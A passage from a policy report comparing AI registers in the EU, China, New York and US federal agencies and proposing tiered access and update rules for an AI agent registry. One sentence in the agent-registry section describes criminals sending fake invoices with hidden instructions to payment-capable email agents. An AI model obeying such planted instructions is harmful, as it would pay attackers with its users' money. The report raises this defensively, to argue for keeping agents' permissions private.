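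One objection to a test based on company size is that a small company can build a powerful model. DeepSeek's V3 needed a third of the compute in the EU's threshold, and a group that stole or downloaded a frontier model would need far less. Using such a test means assuming that dangerous AI will remain expensive. That has been a reasonable assumption for the most advanced model at any given time, but the same capability gets cheaper within a year or two.

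A register of companies is also little help when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers find that one of Halyard's six models gives dangerous medical advice. New York's list would confirm only that Halyard exists, whereas McKernon and colleagues' register could show which of Halyard's models belonged to the same family and what data they were trained on. Officials could then check whether the other models were likely to have the same fault.

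An agent registry that copied either trigger, training compute or company size, would list the companies that supply the models but leave out most of the companies that build agents. The company behind Marta's travel app trains no model and may have twenty employees, so it would not appear in a register of frontier models or in one of large developers, although it chose the agent's tools and gave it access to a means of payment.

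A register can combine the two approaches. New York registers companies but uses a compute threshold to decide which ones, so its register has the weaknesses of measuring models by compute. A register could also use the company as its main entry and list its models underneath, as China's algorithm register lists several products under one algorithm. The company would file its address and owners once and add a line for each new model. With a few dozen developers at most, the burden would be very small.

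Under New York's revenue test, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations doesn't have to register if it has nothing on sale, because it has no revenue. In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the new definition is meant to catch well-funded companies without public products. This definition is close to the trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices, and it would let the office that keeps the register limit how much computing power a developer uses.

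## What the public can see and what only the regulator can see

New York's new office will know who owns each large AI developer and whom to contact about it, but its public list may show only the developers' names. The EU and China also withhold part of what companies file in their registers. Companies don't have to file some of the information outsiders would most like to see.

In the table, "restricted" means that a company or public body files the information and only officials can read it. The EU columns follow Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended AI Act.

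| Information | EU database, public part | EU database, restricted section | China's algorithm register | New York's register of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name | Public | Restricted | Public | Public |
| Contact details | Public | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Name of the system or algorithm | Public | Restricted | Public | Never submitted |
| Purpose | Public | Restricted | Public | Never submitted, but on the developer's website |
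| Data used and operating logic | Public, in brief | Never submitted | Public in outline, details restricted | Never submitted |
| Training datasets | Never submitted | Never submitted | Restricted, possibly optional | Never submitted |
| Assessment of risks | Public summary, from public deployers only | Never submitted | Restricted | Never submitted, but summary on the developer's website |
| Instructions for use | Public | Never submitted | Never submitted | Never submitted |
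| Public bodies that use the system | Public | Restricted | Never submitted | Never submitted |

Officials in the EU can obtain much more than companies file in the register. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some cases its source code. They use the register mainly to find out whom to ask. A journalist or a rejected job applicant has no such power and depends on the public fields.

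### The EU's restricted section

Suppose the company in Gdańsk also sells Sift, a tool that helps police judge how reliable a piece of evidence is. Article 49(4) puts Sift's entry in a "secure non-public section" of the EU database. The same rule covers AI for migration, asylum and border control, as well as biometric systems used in policing or any of those areas. High-risk biometric systems for other uses are listed in the public section.

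An official who opens Sift's entry will learn less about it than the public can learn about Shortlist, because the company completes only seven fields for Sift and thirteen for Shortlist. It gives the names and contact details, the system's identity, its purpose, its status and the member states where it is available. It leaves out the description of the data Sift uses and how Sift works, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The police force completes three fields instead of five, omitting the summaries of its two impact assessments.

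The form is even less helpful for police tools that a provider considers exempt from high-risk status. The restricted version has six of the ordinary form's seven fields and omits the condition on which the provider relies. A regulator can see that a company has claimed an exemption but has to ask why. The public couldn't read the field anyway, so secrecy towards the public can't justify leaving it out. The provider only chooses from four standard grounds, so a leak, which lawmakers may have feared, would reveal little about police work.

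Only the Commission and certain national authorities may read the restricted section. As its national authority, each country must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Police forces may not read the section, although they must refuse to use a high-risk tool that has no entry and must give the web address of the provider's entry when they register their own use. The Commission could let them confirm that an entry exists without opening it, or the provider could send them proof of registration.

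Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can't open the section either. Under the July amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, they can ask the market surveillance authority for information they need for their work. An equality body that already suspects Sift of bias could use this power, but one that has never heard of Sift would have to justify a much broader request.

Some documents are protected even more tightly. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on police premises. The supervising authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

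The restricted section may also fill slowly. The general grace period for older systems used by public authorities lasts until August 2030, though newer systems get none. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* therefore overstates the delay for most systems when it describes a total exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk systems that EU and national authorities use.

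### Critical infrastructure and tests on real people

Article 49(5) requires high-risk AI for critical infrastructure to be registered nationally, but it doesn't specify what the registers must contain or who may read them, so Poland could publish its register while Germany kept its secret. A list of the software that each waterworks depends on would be useful to a saboteur, and with separate registers a single breach would not expose every country. But if a control system failed in one country, officials elsewhere would have to search their own registers to find out who else used it.

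The rule for exempt systems makes no exception for infrastructure, so, read literally, it requires a provider that considers its water-supply tool exempt to register it in the EU's public database. But a high-risk tool for the same waterworks would go into a national register that might be secret.

The public also can't see the entries for most real-world tests, in which a provider tries out a high-risk system on real people before selling it. A test can last six months and be extended for another six. The provider registers it under an EU-wide identification number, names the organisations involved and summarises the plan. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read the entry unless the provider agrees to publish it.

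If the Gdańsk company tested a new version of Shortlist on the supermarket's applicants, it would need their informed consent and would have to give them the test's number. An applicant who searched the public database for that number would normally find nothing, but the number would help a regulator identify the test if the applicant complained.

Police tests can be even less visible. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, so a person may never know they took part. In that case the test must not harm them, and their data must be deleted afterwards. The restricted entry also omits the summary of the test plan, but the supervising authority should already have the full plan because the provider must submit it for approval.

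### What companies tell officials in confidence

The CAC does not publish companies' self-assessments of their algorithms or their scores on the chatbot tests. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because if the company behind Lantern published its sensitive keywords, users would know which words to avoid. Publishing only the score would not carry that risk, and it would let a business customer compare Lantern with other chatbots.

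Under EU law, three audiences get different information about general-purpose models. The public gets a summary of the training content. Companies that build products on a model get documentation covering its capabilities and limits, number of parameters, licence and the origin of its training data. The AI Office can request further details, such as training compute, energy use and test results. The travel company behind Marta's app would be in the second group, so it could learn things about the model that Marta couldn't.

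Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief could steal from a regulator, but it could also slow an investigation into an old incident, because officials might have to ask the company for the same documents again.

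McKernon and colleagues would let only approved government staff read most of their proposed register of frontier models. The public could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

### The case for publicity

People affected by an AI system have a strong interest in knowing that it exists. A rejected candidate who finds the council's entry for Shortlist knows where to complain and can ask whether the tool played a part in the decision. A buyer can compare the declared purpose with a salesperson's promises. Outsiders can also notice when something is missing from a public entry, which they can't do with a confidential file.

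Campaigners made this case while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* opposed any exemption from registration for police and migration authorities, and blamed the Council, which represents national governments, for the loopholes in the draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in a statement on the final Act and migration that affected people and journalists would not be able to find out where authorities were using AI. It attributed the result to pressure from member states, police and the security industry.

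The United States publishes much of what the EU restricts. Federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common use in the inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration enforcement agency, ICE. The department listed more than 200 active uses in January 2026.

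Outsiders learned a good deal from the entries. One covered Mobile Fortify, an app immigration agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The inventory identified the supplier as the Japanese company NEC, settling a question that had been open since the first reports about the app, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 without completing an impact assessment or setting up an appeal process. A comparable European app would have a restricted entry with no field for either safeguard.

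The department also published its classifications. It listed 51 uses as high-impact, a category that requires extra safeguards, and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". One of those 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records for deportation officers. The department justified this by saying that the tool produces only address data and isn't a principal basis for decisions. Readers can dispute that reasoning because it is public. The EU's July amendment removed the equivalent explanation from the form for exempt systems.

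Outsiders compared the department's July update with the January version, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes what they found. The border agency had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its description of the app's safeguards. ICE had moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" and emptied its safeguard fields, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The department had also deleted its entry for a customer service assistant without explanation.

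These discoveries are good evidence that public entries help people notice problems, but weaker evidence that publicity solves them. The department had not answered FedScoop's questions by publication. ICE did retire two contentious tools, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond and one that screened CVs, but nothing in the report connects either decision with public criticism. The inventory was also late: it did not list a translation tool for immigration interviews as in use until a year after ICE started using it, and the news site 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify before the government listed it.

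### The case for confidentiality

Security is the main reason for hiding police and border systems from the public. A suspect who knows which face recognition software the police use could look up its weaknesses, and publishing details of a current investigation could endanger a trial. The AI Act therefore protects public security and criminal proceedings.

An entry can show that the police have a tool without showing when or against whom they use it. A burglar would learn very little from Sift's name, purpose and supplier. The American inventory suggests that a government can routinely publish such information, even about immigration enforcement. It can't prove that publication is harmless, since an agency might not disclose an operation that went wrong. If naming a supplier would create a real danger, the EU could delay publishing only that field.

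Developers of frontier models have other reasons for secrecy. McKernon and colleagues warn that a public register could help thieves and saboteurs by revealing where data centres are and who has access to a model. Test results could show malicious users what a model might help them do. Details of a model's design could help competitors and encourage companies to race each other at the expense of safety.

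These are good reasons to protect particular fields, but they don't justify hiding a whole entry. The European register of chemicals publishes a substance's classification but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential. A frontier register could likewise publish a model's name, purpose and release date, which most companies advertise anyway. Technical details are not always secret either. Meta published the size and training data volume of Llama 3.1.

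Registering also costs little. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) cites a Commission estimate that a company would save about €100 by not having to register an exempt system. That doesn't settle the argument about trade secrets, because the harm from revealing a secret has little to do with the time it takes to fill in a form.

Confidentiality might also make companies more candid, because a developer that expects journalists and competitors to read its answers has a reason to write as little as possible. McKernon and colleagues expect AI companies to resist a private register less than a public one, which would make a private register easier to set up. Officials may have erased fields in the American inventory to avoid embarrassment. But if the inventory had been confidential, nobody outside government would have noticed the deletion.

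A confidential report is useful only if somebody reads and understands it. Outsiders can't tell how often Chinese officials act on companies' self-assessments, or whether those officials open them after approval. A regulator could partly address this by publishing how many files it checked and how many corrections it ordered, without revealing any company's secrets.

Deciding separately whether to publish each field would resolve most of the disagreement. Provider, purpose, status and use by public bodies should normally be public, because people need this information to make complaints and it rarely helps an attacker. Security arrangements and detailed test results should usually stay with the regulator. The hardest cases are short explanations, such as why a provider considers its system exempt. Publishing these by default, while allowing providers to request exceptions, would let outsiders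 check them.

### Three levels of access for an agent registry

The owner of the Lisbon hotel needs to know which company provides Marta's agent and whether it is still in good standing, but doesn't need a list of everything the agent can do. If every agent's tools and permissions were public, a criminal could search for agents that read incoming email and can pay without asking anyone, then send them fake invoices with hidden instructions. Attackers can already find such agents by testing them one by one, but a searchable list would make this much quicker.

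Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a profile that a counterparty such as the hotel can query. It would include a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's provider, its AI models and the tests it has been through. The profile would also show what the agent may do, who approved those permissions and whom it acts for. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

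For Marta's agent, a registry could build on this design with three levels of access:

| Field | Public lookup | Hotel's query | Regulator's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and complaints address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Active, suspended or withdrawn | Same | With dates and reasons |
| Purpose | "Books travel" | Same | Full description |
| Underlying AI model | Name | Name | Name and version |
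| Tools | No | No | Full list |
| Permission to pay | No | Yes or no, for a stated price | Rules for approving payments |
| Marta's identity | No | Only if she agrees | Held by a third party until a legal process requires its release |
| Test results and incidents | No | No | Yes |

It is hard to decide whether the public should see the model's name. An attacker who knows it can try tricks that worked on other products with the same model. But users and researchers need the name when someone discovers a flaw in a model, and China already tells companies to display it in their apps. Similarly, if a payment tool turned out to have a security hole, officials could use the regulator's list of tools to warn every provider that used the tool before criminals found out which agents were vulnerable.

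The query about payment needs careful design. Suppose each of the five bookings costs €250 and the hotel queries the registry separately for each one. If the registry checks each booking against Marta's €600 limit without counting earlier payments, it will approve all five, for a total of €1,250. If it subtracts earlier payments, it will approve only the first two, but Marta will still have paid for one duplicate. To prevent this, her permission would have to specify one booking for one weekend as well as a maximum price.

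A central registry is unlikely to have a record of how much Marta has already spent at other hotels or on flights. The travel company or its payment service would have the current total, so the registry should forward spending queries to them. The registry could still confirm the provider's identity and status itself.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a user's spending limit. If the hotel could ask about any price, it could find any whole-euro limit up to €1,000 with ten well-chosen questions, then raise its price to Marta's limit. The registry could prevent this by making the hotel commit to a price before asking and by limiting repeated queries.

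The registry's own records are another risk, because if hotels, shops and pharmacies check it before every purchase, it will build up a detailed history of what people's agents buy. Hadfield and colleagues recommend collecting little data, setting clear rules on who may use it, and giving agents identifiers that don't reveal the person behind them. In identity systems, such identifiers usually differ for each party that receives them, so a hotel and a pharmacy couldn't combine their records to track Marta.

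The agent could also carry a digitally signed certificate, like the ones that let a browser verify a website. The hotel could check the signature without contacting the registry, so the registry wouldn't learn about the booking. But a certificate can remain valid after the registry has suspended the agent. Making certificates expire after an hour would limit the danger, although a suspended agent could still make five bookings in seconds before then.

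The public part should also keep a history of changes. Outsiders noticed the missing safeguards in the American inventory because they could compare two published versions. A registry that showed when a provider changed an agent's purpose or status would save them this work. It could also record that a confidential field had changed without revealing its contents.

The complaints address may be the most useful field for the hotel owner, because a court order to identify Marta would cost far more than a €250 booking. The travel company can contact her within minutes and cancel the duplicates, so the hotel doesn't need to get her name from the registry.

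## Keeping entries current when the software changes

A hotel that looks up Marta's agent needs an entry that matches the agent on the day of the booking. Each regime requires entries to be updated after certain changes. The EU mainly requires an update when a change affects a product's compliance or purpose, China when a change alters information the company has filed, and New York when the developer's ownership or other reported details change. A software update can change what an agent does without triggering any of these requirements.

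### Substantial modification in the EU

Annex VIII of the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires providers and public deployers to keep their entries up to date. It sets no deadline, and the form has no field for a version number. The company behind Shortlist must record the version and how it relates to earlier ones in technical documentation that the public can't read.

A "substantial modification" triggers a much heavier duty: the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current customer will go on using it. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for.

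Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the law treats the modified product as a new AI system. The company would presumably have to register it before release, but Article 49 doesn't specify whether to create a second entry or edit the first. If the company edited the first, a candidate whom Shortlist rejected in spring could look up the entry in autumn and read about a different product.

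Because planned changes don't require a new assessment, a company can save itself work by planning broadly. If its first assessment covers monthly retraining within stated accuracy limits, it can retrain every month without another one. Schnurr describes the breadth of that first assessment as a strategic choice. Providers of biometric systems that need a certificate must tell the notified body about relevant changes, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. Shortlist has no notified body, so the company decides for itself and has an incentive to classify updates as routine.

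Schnurr's example is a recruitment tool much like Shortlist. A retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider, with a duty to register. Other changes may or may not be substantial, such as using the tool for every job instead of only entry-level ones, retraining it on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying model with a newer version.

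The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. Schnurr wants them to list examples on both sides of the line, as EU guidance on medical software does, and warns against a reading so broad that companies stop improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, would benefit from a narrow reading. The worry is still reasonable, because a company might delay fixing a bias in its tool to avoid a new assessment.

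A system's behaviour can also change when nobody has modified it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's scores. If the first provider recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the alarms may become less reliable.

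### Systems already on the market

For high-risk systems that were on sale before the rules apply, the trigger is instead a significant change in design. The European Parliament and Council explain that such a change requires the provider to comply in full, including with the conformity assessment, but they don't define "significant". The test for substantial modification can't simply supply the definition, because it compares a change with the first conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had.

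*EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament. Before lawmakers adopted the delay, he argued that the timetable encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those systems have the most obligations.

Agents would be harder than most software to keep unchanged for years. Many run on rented models, and when a developer retires a model, the agent's provider has to switch to another. If replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, few agents will stay outside the rules for long. If it doesn't, a provider could replace an old agent piece by piece and never register it.

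### Amendment and cancellation in China

China's algorithm rules have the clearest deadlines. Under Article 24 in the DigiChina translation, a company must amend its filing within 10 working days of a change in the filed information, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service. The authorities cancel the filing if the company fails to do so or loses its business licence. A company that misses a deadline can expect a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

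The form includes the algorithm's version number, so on a strict reading every new version requires an amendment. A company that updated its algorithm weekly would file about fifty amendments a year. If officials took 30 working days to review each one, as they may for a new filing, six would be pending at any time. Companies evidently don't follow this reading, since Qian found that most new versions never appear in the record. The rules for generative AI also leave open whether every new version requires an amendment, as Lantern's case showed.

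China's 2026 rules for AI companions are more specific. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a provider must submit a safety assessment when it passes a million registered users, passes 100,000 monthly users, or makes a major technical change. Whether a change is major is open to argument, but officials can check a user count. The user thresholds also cover a risk that a test based on software changes would miss, because an unchanged service can do more harm as more people come to depend on it.

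### New versions of frontier models

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, along with the information they give to companies that build on the models. It doesn't specify when an updated version becomes a separate model, but it counts training compute cumulatively. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later trained it further with 2 × 10^24 would therefore cross the 10^25 threshold and have to notify the Commission.

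Under Commission guidelines that Schnurr cites, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that adapts a model only for internal use is usually exempt from a provider's duties, but Schnurr points out that it could lose the exemption if the model became essential to a service it sells.

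A new version does not change New York's register, even if Halyard, the imaginary large developer, has to publish a new transparency report for it.

### One agent over a year

Suppose the Gdańsk company launches a new Shortlist in January 2028, this time as an agent. It reads applications, ranks the candidates and writes to them, and a recruiter approves every rejection. In Europe it runs on Halyard's model. The company also opens a version to job seekers in China, where it has filed the ranking algorithm and registered the app, which uses Lantern's model. Five things change during the year:

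| Change | EU database | China's algorithm register | Frontier registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: new version of the underlying model | Unclear | Yes, on a strict reading | New York: no. EU: Halyard must notify the Commission if this is a new model above the threshold |
| May: rewritten system prompt | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| July: tool that pays for job adverts | Update needed; unclear whether also a new assessment | Yes | No |
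| September: accumulated memory | Unclear, unless the company planned for it | Unclear | No |
| November: permission to reject candidates without approval | Probably a new assessment and an updated entry | Probably | No |

The registration of the Chinese app is not in the table because the answer is unclear in every row, as it was for Pantry.

Even if the company didn't change its own code in March, it can't know whether the new model affects compliance until it tests the agent again. If Shortlist has become less accurate for older applicants, the change is probably substantial. Even a smaller difference could make the EU entry's instructions for use wrong, since they have to cover accuracy.

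In May, the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives with every task, gains a sentence telling the agent to give more weight to recent experience. This could push parents returning from leave down the ranking. Schnurr includes prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk. The new sentence adds no capability, but it may decide who gets an interview. Neither register has a field for the prompt, and a description such as "ranks candidates by suitability" would still be true after the change.

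The payment tool is easier to fit into a registry entry, because both the EU and Chinese forms ask about functions. It is harder to tell whether the tool changes the agent's purpose. Placing targeted job adverts is a high-risk use in its own right, but Annex III lists it in the same item as evaluating candidates. Schnurr would presume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial, but considers an expansion within a single listed use ambiguous.

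By September, the agent has stored notes on thousands of hiring decisions and has begun to favour people who resemble those the recruiters chose. If the company planned for this learning, set limits and documented them, EU law doesn't treat it as a substantial modification. If it didn't, the agent still changed gradually, so it is hard to tell when China's ten-working-day period would begin.

November's change is the clearest case under EU law because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. In China, the part of the company's self-assessment that covers how staff can intervene would now be out of date. Suppose instead that the town council had switched on automatic rejections itself, using a setting the company supplied. This would have no further consequences if the company's assessment covered the setting. Otherwise, the council could have become the provider of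 a new high-risk system under EU law when an official turned the setting on.

Wider permissions can also mean that an unregistered agent needs to be registered. If an employer gives a general office assistant access to the applications inbox, the assistant might start comparing candidates even though nobody asked for a recruitment tool. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that markets a product for almost any use is taken to intend high-risk uses too, unless it consistently excludes them, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. That rule helps establish the provider's responsibility, but Schnurr considers the Act poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

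### Ways to keep entries current

The easiest remedy is to include a version number in every entry. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU already have to record one, so publishing it would take almost no extra work. If an agent also reported its version to the businesses it dealt with, they could see when the entry was out of date. But the provider decides which changes get a new number, and Halyard could update its model without the Gdańsk company changing Shortlist's version number.

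A digital fingerprint would be stricter. Software calculates this short code from the agent's prompt, tool list and settings, so the code changes whenever any of them does. It would change even if someone only corrected a spelling mistake, and it couldn't cover a rented model whose files the company never sees.

With automatic updates, nobody would have to remember the form. The software that releases a new version to customers could also send the registry the version number, the model's name, the tools and the permissions. Providers would have to build and secure this connection, which would be a bigger burden for a company of twenty people than for Halyard. A team that released ten small changes a day would send 3,650 updates a year, and few would matter to a regulator. The system would also miss anything that doesn't pass through a release, including September's memory and a setting changed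 by the council, and it couldn't determine whether a change was substantial.

Expiry dates work even when a provider does nothing, which makes them the best remedy for abandoned entries. Certificates for Annex III systems in the EU last at most four years, New York's disclosure statements last two, and McKernon and colleagues proposed confirming entries every six months. If an entry becomes wrong at a random moment and nobody corrects it before renewal, it stays wrong for half the period on average, which is two years, one year or three months respectively. Shorter periods mean more paperwork for agents that haven't changed. If businesses refused agents with expired entries, a missed email could stop a good agent from working.

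A registry could instead require a new filing only when an agent's permissions change. This would catch the two changes in Shortlist's year that gave it new powers, the payment tool and the automatic rejections, without requiring a filing for every prompt edit. But it would miss the prompt that disadvantaged returning parents. A better model can also do more with the same permissions, especially if the agent may browse the web or run code. And companies could request broad permissions at the start to avoid filing again, much as they can plan broadly in an EU conformity assessment. The registry would need to compare the permissions an agent has with those it uses, and question any that stay unused for months.

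The most practical arrangement would combine an automatic log of versions, a proper filing for each new permission, and entries that expire after perhaps six months. The log would let an investigator find out which model and prompt were in use when Shortlist rejected someone. Memory would need a separate check, because it builds up without a release or a new permission. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. The company could have Shortlist rank the same test applications at each renewal and compare the results with January's. This would take staff time, and the company would have to keep the test applications out of Shortlist's memory.

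## How complete and accurate registers have been

A register can contain outdated entries, and it can also lack entries that companies never filed. Coverage is hard to measure because officials can easily count the entries but usually don't know how many products should be listed. They may never have heard of the missing ones.

A register of 900 chatbots has 90% coverage if 1,000 chatbots belong on it and 9% if 10,000 do. Entries that don't belong, such as an algorithm somebody filed just to be safe, make coverage look better than it is.

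The EU database has not opened, so it has no record to judge. The available evidence comes from China's filings, from British and American public bodies that must list their own AI, and from a New York City law on hiring software.

### Enforcement in China

China had 611 filed generative AI services on 1 November 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), and about twice as many a year later. Coverage improved only if the number of services open to the public grew more slowly than the number filed. The number open to the public may have grown faster, since good models became much cheaper to rent over the same period.

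Enforcement reports don't settle how complete and accurate the registers have been. In November 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered changes to some of a batch of apps and removed others from stores, but the offence was failing to label AI-generated content. Shanghai's office ran a campaign at around the same time to make generative AI companies follow the rules. In July 2023 an app store removed ChatGPT apps over missing paperwork, but under older rules.

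The CAC doesn't appear to publish how many unfiled services it catches, and nobody seems to have estimated how many exist. It does publish figures for other campaigns. Bird & Bird report that it dealt with more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, many of them in AI-generated marketing.

A researcher could estimate coverage roughly without much difficulty, because a filed service must display its number. They could pick 100 public chatbots at random and look each one up on the CAC's list. If 80 were there, coverage would be about 80%, give or take eight percentage points. The sample would have to include websites as well as apps, because app stores already check for filings and a sample of apps alone would overstate coverage.

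### American agencies' inventories

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later made the requirement law. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three had reported none. GAO compared the entries with the official instructions and found that only five agencies had given complete information for every use. The other 15 that reported uses had gaps or errors in their lists, such as not stating whether a system was in operation or still being planned. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. Stanford researchers had found similar problems earlier, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*.

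GAO's results are mainly evidence about accuracy, because comparing entries with instructions can reveal an empty field but not a use that nobody reported.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects the lists for the White House, published the latest combined inventory on 14 April 2026. It has 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Sources differ on how much the inventory grew. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 69%, which is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). The 1,757 figure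 may come from a count made before every agency had reported.

Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, more than a quarter of the overall increase from 2,133. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it had started to include research and development projects. If NASA had roughly the same projects in both years, its 2024 list covered about 4% of what it now counts. But the rules generally exempt research unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency, so NASA may have listed too little in 2024 or too much in 2025.

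The total also depends on what agencies may leave out. The Defense Department is exempt from the public inventory, but its officials told GAO that it had 378 uses as of February 2026, which would put it third among the agencies, behind the health department and NASA. Brookings says the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

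Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, because listing every use of them would be impracticable. More than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot, but because of bulk reporting, the AI that most civil servants use hardly affects the count.

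Auditors with inside access have found missing AI uses that an outsider could not have identified from the public lists. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared the department's internal and public lists and found 66 uses that the department had withheld without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. Its inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

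### Complete fields with little in them

The inventories have become more complete in some respects. After its 2023 review, GAO told DHS to correct its inventory. GAO still found gaps in the next version, but in February 2026 it found that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information.

That finding covered only whether the information was present, without assessing whether it was useful. The entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, has a field about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights. The department answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results. ICE also states in the entry that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app, so it may be unclear to readers who does the monitoring.

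Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accuse DHS of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. They also argue that the public can't use the inventory to assess the risks of particular systems. The second complaint is compatible with GAO's finding, since a department can fill in every field and still write almost nothing an outsider could check.

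Many fields in US federal agencies' AI inventories are still empty. Agencies must describe the safeguards for "high-impact" uses, which could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, gave less detail in 2025 than in 2024. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department might be taking as much care as before, but the missing detail made this harder to believe.

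Comparing lists from different years is difficult because some agencies don't give each AI use a permanent identification number. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and found 2025 matches for only about half of the 2024 entries. Some of the unmatched projects had presumably ended, while others may have been renamed.

### Public registers in Britain and New York City

The British government publishes descriptions of its algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template it introduced in November 2021. Pilot projects produced the first six records in 2022, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the template. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

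The government had also promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March of that year. It met that target, so coverage was 100% by its own measure. But the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, so any tool they overlooked was missing from both the register and the total used to calculate coverage. The target also left out the public bodies attached to departments, although many of them have a duty to publish.

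The American inventory includes abandoned projects and ideas that agencies have not yet built. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance allows departments to withhold a record if publishing it would harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or would help people cheat a process. The American total is about 29 times the British one, but this doesn't mean the American government uses 29 times as much AI.

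New York City also reports on its own algorithms every year, and in March 2026 it announced a record number of tools. But the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). His auditors were concerned that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A new office to examine the tools and handle public complaints was due by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts there but announced nothing further.

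### New York City's law on hiring software

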